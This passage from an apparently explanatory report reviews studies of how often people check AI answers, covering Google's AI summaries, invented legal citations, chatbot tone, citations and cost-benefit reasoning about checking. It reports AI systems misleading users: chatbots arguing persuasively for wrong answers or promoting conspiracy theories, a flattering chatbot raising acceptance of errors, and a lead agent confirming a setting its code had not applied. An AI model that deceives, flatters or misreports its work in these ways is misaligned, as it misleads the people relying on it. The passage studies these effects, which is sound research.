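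Participants also improved quickly with feedback. After they saw how their first three programs had performed, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. This increase is about as large as the difference between adjacent skill levels. They were no more likely to run extra checks in the second round, but they recognised more of the defects. Part of the gain may be due to practice, and part to learning that the tasks could contain traps.

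Visible failures may have made participants more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

### A scientist supervising a team of agents

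An expert who supervises several agents at once has the added difficulty that nobody can read everything the agents produce. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, kept full logs of such work at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that used a powerful X-ray source to study films of nanoparticles. A lead agent passed tasks to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the images, chose where to measure next and produced live plots and reports. The team worked for more than 50 hours over three sessions. Afterwards, an AI system used the logs to work out who had introduced, caught and fixed each error.

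The scientist caught 3 of the 24 errors by specialist agents in the first session (12%), 8 of 64 in the second (12%) and 15 of 57 in the third (26%). The scientist also caught 23%, 5% and 17% of the lead agent's errors in those sessions. The agents caught the rest, including many of their own mistakes.

These figures show how the team divided the work of catching errors, and they come from one person at one instrument. They are not detection rates, because the logs include only errors that someone noticed. The shares would be lower if they also counted the errors that everyone missed. But the agents often corrected an error before the scientist had a chance to, which makes the scientist's contribution look smaller.

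The agents often diagnosed problems by looking through code and logs, while the scientist often spotted results in the plots that made no physical sense, such as an orientation assigned to a place where the data had no valid peak. In one case, the scientist asked for a minimum step of 0.01 mm between measurements, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then saw from a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent found and corrected the fault in the code.

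Expertise may help more with some errors than with others. About a third of the corrections in the first two sessions concerned methods or science rather than the running of the system, compared with 53% in the third. The scientist also caught a larger share of the specialist agents' errors in the third session than in any other session.

The volume of text alone made complete checking impractical. In each session, the team exchanged between 1,362 and 1,881 messages, totaling roughly two million tokens (pieces of words) or more, and the scientist wrote less than 1% of that text. The agents also acted quickly, typically making the first edit within three or four minutes when they carried out one of the scientist's decisions in code.

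The agents also checked the scientist's work. According to the logs, the scientist made 21 errors, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught 19 of them.

### Time pressure and confidence

None of these studies compared professionals who had plenty of time with professionals who had little, so the effect of time pressure on experts is uncertain. Goulas and colleagues think it could make teachers either rely on the AI more or judge for themselves. The programming study offers some indirect evidence, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time it takes to fix a defect after finding it. But participants decided when they were finished, and many stopped before trying anything that could have exposed the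 problem. In the earlier interviews, people said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when the task seemed unimportant. One participant in the main study also reported checking less because its tasks felt low-stakes.

Participants in the programming study seldom knew when they had missed a defect. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the program met every requirement. They gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of the 43 attempts (79%) in which a silent defect survived. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Seeing their results between rounds improved their work but barely changed their confidence. Less experienced programmers missed more defects but were not correspondingly less confident. However, the study included only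 seven advanced programmers, too few to show whether experts are better at sensing their own misses.

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings were informative only relative to a person's usual level, since people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. A manager reviewing AI-assisted work might therefore learn more from asking "Did you check this more or less carefully than usual?" than from asking "Are you sure it's right?"

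## How often do people check AI answers in everyday use?

Outside experiments, people can read an AI answer and move on without judging it. Browsing records show that Google users rarely open the sources behind an AI answer. In an experiment that put web search next to a chatbot, people looked elsewhere much more often, but about equally often for right and wrong answers.

### Clicks on Google's AI summaries

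Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results, with links to the pages they cite. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing in March 2025 of 900 American adults from a survey panel who had installed an app that tracked the pages they visited. About 18% of their searches produced an AI summary. When one appeared, they clicked on a source cited in it on 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result on 8%. Without a summary, they clicked on a result on 15% of visits.

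Pew recorded only what people did next, so these figures don't prove that 91% of summaries went unchecked. On 26% of pages with a summary, people left the browser. On most of the rest, they went to another Google page or to a site that was not among the results. Some of them may have been checking the answer by rephrasing the question or visiting a site they already trusted. People who clicked on a source may only have wanted to read more.

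The gap between 8% and 15% may also have causes other than the summaries. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of one- and two-word searches. Many very short searches are probably attempts to reach a particular website, and these tend to end in a click with or without a summary.

### Doubts that users express to a chatbot

Chatbot companies can see whether users question a reply within the conversation. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used AI classifiers to look for 11 behaviours, including fact-checking, in 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026. In about an eighth of the conversations, Claude produced something like a document, app or piece of code. Users were less likely in these conversations than in the rest to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points), ask Claude to explain its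 reasoning (3.1 points) or point out missing context (5.2 points).

ThePrint's headline, *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI*, wrongly presents one of these differences as a rate. Users must have checked facts in at least 3.7% of the conversations in which Claude produced no such output, because the rate was 3.7 percentage points lower in the conversations with that output and cannot be below zero.

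Anthropic suggests that polished work may look finished and so discourage questions, but also notes that accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks and that users may test code by running it outside the chat. The analysis misses checks that users make in another browser tab or from memory. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it also leaves out people who took the first reply and left, who may have checked even less. Within the sample, users who built on earlier replies were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users who did not.

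### A chatbot with web search beside it

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested what people do when checking is easy. They analysed the behaviour of 199 people who each answered six multiple-choice questions online. Each question page showed an answer from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with links to sources. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. A button below each answer opened Google's results for the question, and participants could also use any other website or chatbot.

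The researchers chose questions on which online sources are confusing or contradict each other. One asked which single man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, but the correct answer was the Champawat tigress.

A browser extension recorded which pages participants opened. They opened at least one outside page on about 62% of the questions. Excluding AI tools, most people opened a web page either for every question (82 people) or for none (63), and only 54 did so for some questions but not others. Participants rarely followed the chatbot's own links, which made up 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited, or roughly 20 visits for 1,194 answers.

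Participants were not measurably more or less likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong. Of the traits Yazan and colleagues measured, trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of whether people looked elsewhere. People with more trust were less likely to open outside pages and more likely to send the chatbot a follow-up message. Participants were more likely to open ordinary web pages when they thought a question would be hard for a chatbot. Knowledge of AI terms did not predict checking, although people who knew more of them did better when the chatbot was wrong.

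Yazan and colleagues interpret trust as an existing attitude that determines whether people check. However, they measured trust after the task, so checking could also have affected trust. Someone who had just found several web pages contradicting the chatbot might well report less trust in chatbots.

#### Did easy access to search reduce overreliance?

The experiment can't show how often people check AI answers in everyday use, because every participant had access to search. It shows only that some overreliance remained. Yazan and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on medical questions, in which web search reduced blind agreement with an AI and improved accuracy. Even so, people with the AI did worse overall than people without it.

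The remaining overreliance depended partly on tone. Half of the participants, roughly, saw a neutral chatbot, and the others saw a warm one that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The statistical models that Yazan and colleagues fitted imply the following rates for a typical participant:

| | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 35% | 53% |
| Right answers accepted | 75% | 85% |
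| Discrimination | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Response bias | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In Yazan and colleagues' models, the warm tone's effects on acceptance of right and wrong answers were about the same size. The tone therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, with little effect on their ability to tell right from wrong. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, which was statistically significant, while the effect on right answers narrowly missed the threshold.

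Participants who rejected a wrong answer often did not choose the right one. When the chatbot was wrong, a typical participant chose the correct option only about 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model used. The other incorrect options were also common errors from search results, so a person who rightly doubted the chatbot could easily pick another wrong answer.

Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were not measurably more accurate. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with another AI as an alternative to web search, but their evidence for this advice is weak. Individual participants did no better on questions where they consulted more AI pages than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of people who use several AI tools. Consulting other AI tools was also associated with higher accuracy mainly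 when the chatbot was already right.

People probably check AI answers less in everyday life than in this experiment, where participants had a search button in front of them and knew that an extension was recording their browsing. Most people who started the survey dropped out after learning about the extension, so those who stayed may not be typical. The questions were also unusually hard to settle by searching, so checks might succeed more often on everyday questions.

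### What people say about their own checking

Participants' accounts of their checking differed from their browsing records. After the task, Yazan and colleagues asked them how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. In their written replies, 33 people said they always checked, 51 didn't mention checking, and 115 described checking under certain conditions. But only 54 people opened ordinary web pages for some questions and not for others.

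The rest may still have described themselves accurately. A person who checks only when an answer seems doubtful might have doubted all six answers or none, and some may have counted a follow-up message to the chatbot as a check. But a survey question like "Do you check AI answers?" would group together people with very different habits. Many participants also said they checked when an answer sounded wrong, yet wrong answers did not prompt more checking than right ones.

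Some people say they don't check AI answers. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026) describes usually trusting whatever Google's AI says, despite being a reporter who covers AI.

### Invented citations in court filings

When a court filing cites a case that AI invented, the lawyer or self-represented person who filed it did not catch the mistake. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the database contained 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

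People can miss these mistakes even when they have more than one chance to catch them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the decisions, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. In a more recent Delaware case, described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge held three lawyers responsible for a brief with invented authorities. One said he had received the brief at the last minute.

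The database shows that professionals sometimes fail to check AI answers, or check them badly, even when their reputations are at stake. It can't show how often, because that would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, how many invented citations they removed before filing, and how many went unnoticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and the database includes those only when a court reported them.

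The same tally could come from very different totals. If courts and opponents exposed half of all American filings by lawyers with invented citations, the 361 cases from 2026 would mean there were about 720 such filings, or about 18,000 if they exposed one in fifty. Both rates are made up for illustration, since nobody knows the real one.

The rise in cases is also hard to interpret. Lawyers may be checking less or using AI more, or judges may have become more alert. The number of cases also depends on how many citations AI tools invent. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with the best version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more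 cases per document, and more obscure ones, which gave the reader more to check.

Invented cases are among the easier legal errors to detect, because a search in a legal database shows that they don't exist. Someone has to read the decision to find out that a real case doesn't support the claim attached to it. The tally therefore probably misses a larger share of these errors than of invented cases.

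People sometimes file legal briefs without noticing the citation errors in them. In a blog post, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu and colleagues report that their automated checker found more than ten such errors in appeal briefs from before lawyers commonly used AI. One brief gave a volume number as 216 instead of 276. These human errors were much less serious than invented cases.

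### How often Google's AI summaries are wrong

The risk of not checking AI answers depends on how often they are wrong. At the request of *The New York Times*, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on 4,326 searches, using factual questions from a set called SimpleQA. TechSpot reports that the summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% by February 2026, after Google moved to a newer model. Google has released more models since then, so the current error rate may be lower than 9%.

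Google called the test flawed because the questions don't resemble what people usually search for. The summaries might do better on common questions, or worse on questions with no single clear answer. Oumi also used AI to judge whether the summaries were correct, but it checked the AI's accuracy by hand and took that into account.

TechSpot estimates that the error rate could produce more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. That estimate assumes all of Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year produce a summary. If only 18% did, as in Pew's March 2025 data, a 9% error rate would mean about 9 million an hour. Both estimates assume the test questions are typical of real searches.

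A user who opened the pages cited in a summary would often fail to confirm a correct answer. According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56% between the two tests.

### How many errors get through

We can estimate how many wrong answers people accept without checking by multiplying the error rate, the chance that a person doesn't check, and the chance that a person who doesn't check misses the error. Oumi's test gives an error rate of 9%. We can assume a 91% chance of not checking, the share of visits on which Pew saw no click on a source or result, and an 80% chance of missing the error, roughly the share of wrong chatbot answers that Shaw and Nave's participants adopted. The result is 0.09 × 0.91 × 0.80, or about 66 accepted errors per 1,000 answers.

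People who check can also miss errors, so the table uses an assumed miss rate of 50%. It compares this first case with two others. In the second, 37% of answers go unchecked, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. In the third, a hypothetical better model is wrong 3% of the time, and nobody checks its answers.

| Per 1,000 answers | Few people check | Most people check | Better model, nobody checks |
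|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 90 | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong answers left unchecked | 82 | 33 | 30 |
| Errors accepted without a check | 66 | 27 | 24 |
| Errors accepted despite a check | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| All accepted errors | 70 | 55 | 24 |

Only the 9% error rate comes from a test of the product itself. The other values are assumptions, some of them borrowed from different tasks, so the totals are illustrations, not estimates of what happens on Google.

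Under these assumptions, people in the second case check seven times as many answers as in the first but accept only about a fifth fewer errors, because half of their checks fail. If every check succeeded, they would accept 27 errors instead of 55. Users of the better model accept the fewest errors, although they accept a slightly larger share of the errors it makes (80%, against 77% in the first case).

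The calculation also assumes that people check wrong answers no more often than right ones. Yazan and colleagues found no measurable difference between the two rates in their experiment. If people directed the same amount of checking at the answers most likely to be wrong, they would catch more errors.

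## Why do people miss mistakes they could have found?

People could have caught many of the mistakes described so far. Shaw and Nave's participants could have found that the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle was wrong by adding two numbers, and the people Yazan and colleagues studied were free to consult sources other than the chatbot. Researchers offer several explanations for such misses: checking takes effort, fluent text seems competent, people seldom learn which answers were wrong, and rare errors are easy to overlook. These explanations are compatible, and a simple rule about when a check is worth making helps connect them.

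### Checking takes effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is largely a strategic choice. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they would gain from it, and they accept the AI's answer when the effort isn't worth it. In its simplest form, this means that a person should check an answer when

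p × q × L > k

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, q is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and k is the time and effort checking takes.

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs $20. A check takes two minutes, which the person values at 50 cents, and finds half of all errors. The rule then gives opposite advice for an assistant that is usually right and one that is often wrong:

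| | Wrong 3% of the time | Wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average saving from one check | $0.30 | $3.00 |
| Cost of one check | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total cost per 1,000 answers if the person checks none | $600 | $6,000 |
| Total cost per 1,000 answers if the person checks all | $800 | $3,500 |
| Detection rate of someone who follows the rule | 0% | 50% |

With these values, checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of answers are wrong. Apart from errors that are obvious at a glance, someone who follows this rule catches none of the better assistant's mistakes and half of the worse one's. They still accept fewer wrong answers from the better assistant (30 per 1,000, against 150), so a low detection rate can result from a sensible decision not to check a reliable assistant.

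Not checking can also be sensible when someone else bears most of the loss. An employee who would bear only $2 of the $20 loss has no reason to check an answer unless it is more likely wrong than right.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong 20% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, that route went through a wall.

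The results mostly fit the account. On small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the highlighted route made no difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes, where tracing a highlighted route takes far less effort than finding one, it reduced overreliance. When Vasconcelos and colleagues replaced the highlighting with written directions ("left, up, right"), the benefit disappeared, presumably because the directions were hard to follow. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. They had predicted that the highlighted route would help on medium-sized mazes too, but found no clear effect there.

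In one version, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but the result suggests that people don't follow an AI's answer out of habit once its error is obvious.

The explanations in these mazes were easy to check, because every wrong suggestion came with a line that crossed a wall, which anyone can see. But a language model can support a wrong answer with several true statements and one false one, and a reader may need outside knowledge to find the false one.

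The rule also depends on the chance that a check succeeds, which can be poor for web searches. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. People who have been misled by a search, or who suspect that searching would confuse them, have less reason to check.

The effort of checking can't explain why people would abandon a right answer they already had, since keeping it takes no effort. The rule also requires people to know how likely an answer is to be wrong. They usually don't, so they have to guess from how the answer reads and what they remember of the assistant's record.

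### Fluent answers seem competent

People often hesitate or word things clumsily when they don't know the answer. A language model can write just as smoothly when its facts are wrong as when they are right, so readers who judge an answer by its fluency will underestimate the chance of error.

Anderl and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Yazan and colleagues, compared conversational answers with static text like Wikipedia's. The conversational form made information seem more credible and people worse at detecting inaccuracies. At least one other comparison of the two formats found no difference in credibility.

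Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* describes a study in which users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. This suggests that eloquence can offset the effect of errors on ratings. But the ratings don't show what share of the errors users noticed. Users might also have given equal ratings because they paid little attention to either style or accuracy, and only testing a curt chatbot that gave incorrect information would help to tell these explanations apart.

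Friendliness seems to have a similar effect, though it doesn't always increase overreliance. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which more conversational chatbots led users to set aside more of their usual doubts about machines, even when the information was badly wrong. A verification tool may restore some scepticism. Yazan and colleagues cite a study of financial advice in which people trusted an extroverted AI adviser more, although its guidance was objectively worse. However, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that a chatbot's politeness made people less likely to fall for its errors in a difficult quiz.

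Jones and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that argument itself can mislead. In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (average confidence was 95%), and the advice on it was always wrong. Some students discussed this question with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the wrong answer. Others saw only a one-line message naming the wrong answer as correct.

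The one-line message changed the minds of 17% of students, and the conversation changed the minds of 42%. The researchers told only the students who saw the one-line message that the advice came from an AI, which may explain part of the difference. Still, 42% is far above the roughly 3% that Jones and colleagues would have expected by chance from students this confident.

A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants told to defend a given answer. On the last question, human advisers persuaded people 65% of the time when defending a true answer and 33% when defending a false one. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. This could mean that people are better at telling good advice from bad when it comes from a person, but the difference between the two gaps (32 and 15 percentage points) wasn't statistically significant.

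Human advisers did especially badly when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected earlier, persuading people only 26% of the time. Perhaps their arguments were half-hearted, or they knew too little to invent good ones. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers'.

Arguments can also help people tell true answers from false ones, because they give people something to test against what they know. In the third experiment, Jones and colleagues also looked at the earlier questions, on which people had been confident but wrong about as often as they had been confident and right. Among students who never learned the correct answers, a conversation persuaded people of 81% of true answers and 48% of false ones, compared with 25% and 32% for the one-line message. The conversations made people more willing to accept any advice, but also raised discrimination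 from about zero to about 0.9.

When people know little, that advantage seems to disappear. Two other experiments by Jones and colleagues ended with a question that participants had been least sure about, and the AI was about as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in which 3,996 Americans each talked to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Depending on their instructions, the chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and debunking had no consistent advantage. People rated the chatbots that promoted a theory as more informative than those that debunked it. Still, large changes of mind were more common after debunking, and later corrections reversed the effect of the false arguments.

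The chatbots in both projects had instructions to persuade, which ordinary assistants normally don't have. The results show how much a fluent argument can mislead people, but everyday answers probably mislead them less.

### People seldom learn which answers were wrong

Someone who asks a chatbot about a historical event or a tax rule may never find out whether the answer was right, unlike a weather forecaster, who sees every day how yesterday's forecast turned out. Without such feedback, people can't easily learn how often an assistant is wrong or what its wrong answers look like.

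Jones and colleagues tested the effect of feedback by varying what happened on the first four questions. The adviser was either right on all four or wrong on all four, and the researchers told only half of the students the correct answer after each one. Then came the fifth question, with its wrong advice. Among students who had conversations, these are the shares whom the AI talked out of their right answer:

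| | AI right on the first four questions | AI wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students who learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students who did not | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students were much less likely to follow an adviser with a bad record. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no statistically significant difference, and the higher figure for the bad adviser may be due to chance.

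Jones and colleagues summarise the top row as people learning to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones. That is true, but the advice on the fifth question was always wrong, so 67% is how often a previously reliable adviser misled people. When the adviser had been right until then, students with feedback were misled more often than students without it. Students learned from the feedback how far to trust the adviser, which protected them from a bad adviser but made them more likely to accept a good adviser's rare mistake.

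The pattern was similar when people had been unsure of the last question. With feedback, people followed the adviser's last answer 61% of the time even when its previous four had all been wrong, compared with 95% when they had all been right. Without feedback, both figures were about 90%. In these two experiments, the advice on the last question was right about half the time, so following it was sometimes a good decision.

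People without feedback had some sense of the adviser's quality. They rated how often it had said incorrect things on a seven-point scale, giving the consistently wrong adviser a 4.0 and the consistently right one a 3.0. But this suspicion did not make them less likely to follow the wrong adviser's advice.

The participants who got feedback also tended to start with high trust, which fell when they saw errors. In the first experiment, an adviser that was right half the time persuaded 77% of the people it disagreed with on the first question, but only 54% on the fourth. If trust generally starts high and only evidence of errors lowers it, people who never see the errors will keep trusting the advice.

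Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, offers a formula for how such beliefs might change. It is a theoretical proposal without new data, and it assumes that people find out whether each answer was right. A person's estimate of an assistant's reliability is

(κ × r + m) / (κ + n)

where r is the reliability that someone has told the person to expect, n is the number of answers seen so far, and m is the number that turned out to be right. The weight κ is the number of answers that the initial statement is worth to that person.

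The formula also shows what can happen when feedback is missing. Suppose a user hears that an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and gives this statement as much weight as 10 answers. The true error rate is 9%, and checking involves the same trade-off as in the earlier example. The user starts by checking every answer, as the rule recommends. After 200 answers, 18 have been wrong, but the checks have found only 9.

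If the user counts the other 9 as right, the estimated reliability is (10 × 0.9 + 191) / 210, or 95.2%. The estimated error rate is then 4.8%, just under the 5% at which checking is worth its cost, so the user stops checking, even though each check still saves 90 cents on average and costs 50. With full feedback, the estimated error rate would have been 9.0%, and the user would have kept checking.

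Once this user stops checking, they will notice even fewer errors, and the assistant will seem even better. A careful person could allow for the errors that checks miss, but they would need to know how many the checks miss, which also takes feedback.

### Rare errors are easier to overlook

People who search images for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Searchers who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a target. Needing stronger evidence is a shift in response bias, and it can happen without reducing their discrimination, which is their ability to tell targets from other objects.

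A shift of this kind could greatly reduce the number of AI mistakes people catch. Shaw and Nave's participants with pay and feedback rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers and 8% of its right ones. If rarer mistakes raised their response bias from 0.8 to 1.4 but didn't change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, they would reject about 21% of wrong answers, half as many as before, and 2% of right ones.

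The evidence that people miss more AI mistakes when mistakes are rare is indirect. Trattner cites research on automated aids in which people monitored an aid less once it had proved reliable, and checked its advice more if they had experienced its failures than if they had only heard about them. Jones and colleagues provide closer evidence: students who received feedback were three times as likely to fall for a wrong answer after four right ones as after four wrong ones. But four straight errors are a much stronger signal than a moderately higher error rate. A more direct test would place the same wrong answers among many right ones for some people and among few for others, then compare how often each group caught them.

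If the low-prevalence effect applies, people catch mistakes and reject right answers less often in ordinary use than in the many experiments where a fifth to a half of the AI's answers are wrong. The gap should be largest when researchers reveal the correct answers during the experiment, because participants then learn that errors are common. Without this feedback, many participants may never realise how often the AI is wrong, so a high error rate would affect their behaviour less.

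### Seen errors lower trust, but not by much

Even when people see an AI fail, they may not adjust their trust as much as its record warrants. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The tool failed one, three or five times, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

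Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them. On average, they bid 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

The tool's success rate was 44% lower for the group that saw the most failures than for the group that saw the fewest (50% versus 90%), but bids were only 22% lower. Participants also bid well below 45 cents, the value of a 90% chance of winning 50 cents. They had to write the request themselves, so some may have doubted their own ability to use the tool. That could explain why all the bids were low, but it doesn't obviously explain why bids varied so little with the tool's record.

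Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to reduce trust more, because they are more surprising and make a tool seem unpredictable. The average bids were 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the same holds for written answers, a glaring mistake makes people little more cautious than an obscure one does. There were hints of an effect among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only in an exploratory analysis.

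The experiment measured willingness to use a tool, so it can't show whether people who have seen more failures catch more of the later ones. It also made every failure easy to see. In everyday use, people lose trust only over the mistakes they notice, so their trust should fall even less than it did in the experiment.

### Which answer features should help

The cost-benefit account is the clearest reason to expect answer features to help. In the earlier example, a two-minute check was worthwhile only if at least 5% of answers were wrong. If a citation led straight to the relevant sentence and cut the check to 20 seconds, the check would be worthwhile at an error rate of less than 1%. But a feature that takes as much work to verify as the answer itself should make no difference, as with the written directions in the maze experiments.

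If fluent text makes answers seem competent, then features that add more of it could mislead some readers. A paragraph of supporting detail, for example, would help readers who know the subject by giving them more to test, but it would make other readers more likely to believe the answer even when it is wrong.

The lack of feedback is harder to fix by showing something next to a single answer, because people need to find out whether earlier answers were right. For example, they can learn to use a stated confidence level only if they sometimes find out whether the confident answers were correct.

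When errors are rare, a general warning makes users equally suspicious of every answer, and by Trattner's formula its effect fades as they see one apparently correct answer after another. A feature that flags doubtful answers should work better. Suppose an assistant gets 30 of 1,000 answers wrong and flags 100 answers, including 20 of the wrong ones. One in five flagged answers is then wrong, compared with about one in ninety of the rest. With the costs from the earlier example, a user who would otherwise check nothing now has good reason to check the flagged answers. Checking them costs $50 and finds 10 errors, which saves $200 and raises the detection rate from zero to a third.

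## Do citations help people catch errors?

A citation shows readers where to check an AI answer, which should make checking easier. It also makes the answer look well researched, which could lead readers to accept it without opening the source. Citations should improve discrimination if they mainly make checking easier, but if they mainly make answers look credible, they should shift response bias towards accepting answers, right or wrong.

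### Sources and explanations have different effects

The experiment by Kim and colleagues is well suited to separating these effects. 308 American adults each answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, and it came with or without an explanation (a paragraph of supporting details) and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, on randomly assigned questions. The researchers prepared the explanations in mid-2024 with ChatGPT and took the links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves, and they never learned whether Theta had been right.

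| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The last two columns show discrimination (d') and response bias (c), calculated from the group averages. Sources raised discrimination by 0.48 when there was no explanation and by 0.27 when there was one, and barely changed response bias. Explanations raised response bias by about 0.25 with or without sources, meaning people became more willing to accept any answer. Their effect on discrimination was small and inconsistent. People caught barely more errors with both sources and an explanation than with neither.

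Discrimination starts below zero because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. Someone who ignored Theta and got 40% of such questions right would reject 40% of Theta's wrong answers and 60% of its right ones, which gives a discrimination of −0.51. Sources moved participants from being misled by these questions to doing slightly better than chance.

The best combination of features also depends on how often the assistant is right. Theta was right half the time, and participants gave the most correct final answers with sources alone (52.6%, against 51.5% with both features and 44.5% with neither). If they had accepted and rejected answers at the same rates with an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would have got 74% right with both features and 69% with sources alone. Accepting all of that assistant's answers would have been better than either,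 with 90% right. Using both features and using sources alone would be equally accurate with an assistant that was right 57% of the time.

### Most people never opened a source

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for all four answers that had them. This is more clicking than Pew recorded on Google, but it still means that people ignored the links about three quarters of the time. They did better when they opened one:

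| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a source | 37.0% | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| Had sources but opened none | 24.2% | 74.8% | −0.03 |
| Had no sources | 19.5% | 72.7% | −0.26 |

Participants chose whether to click, so the first two rows may partly reflect differences between careful and careless people. But it makes sense that reading the sources helped, because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. In comments at the end, 45 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when the sources contradicted it.

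Even so, people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers. One likely reason is that the links led to whole web pages. For the question about Brazil's share of South America's population, one version of the answer linked to the CIA's page on Brazil and to two population websites. A reader had to find two figures on different pages and compare them. Participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Everyone received the same $3.75, so spending the extra minute didn't increase their pay.

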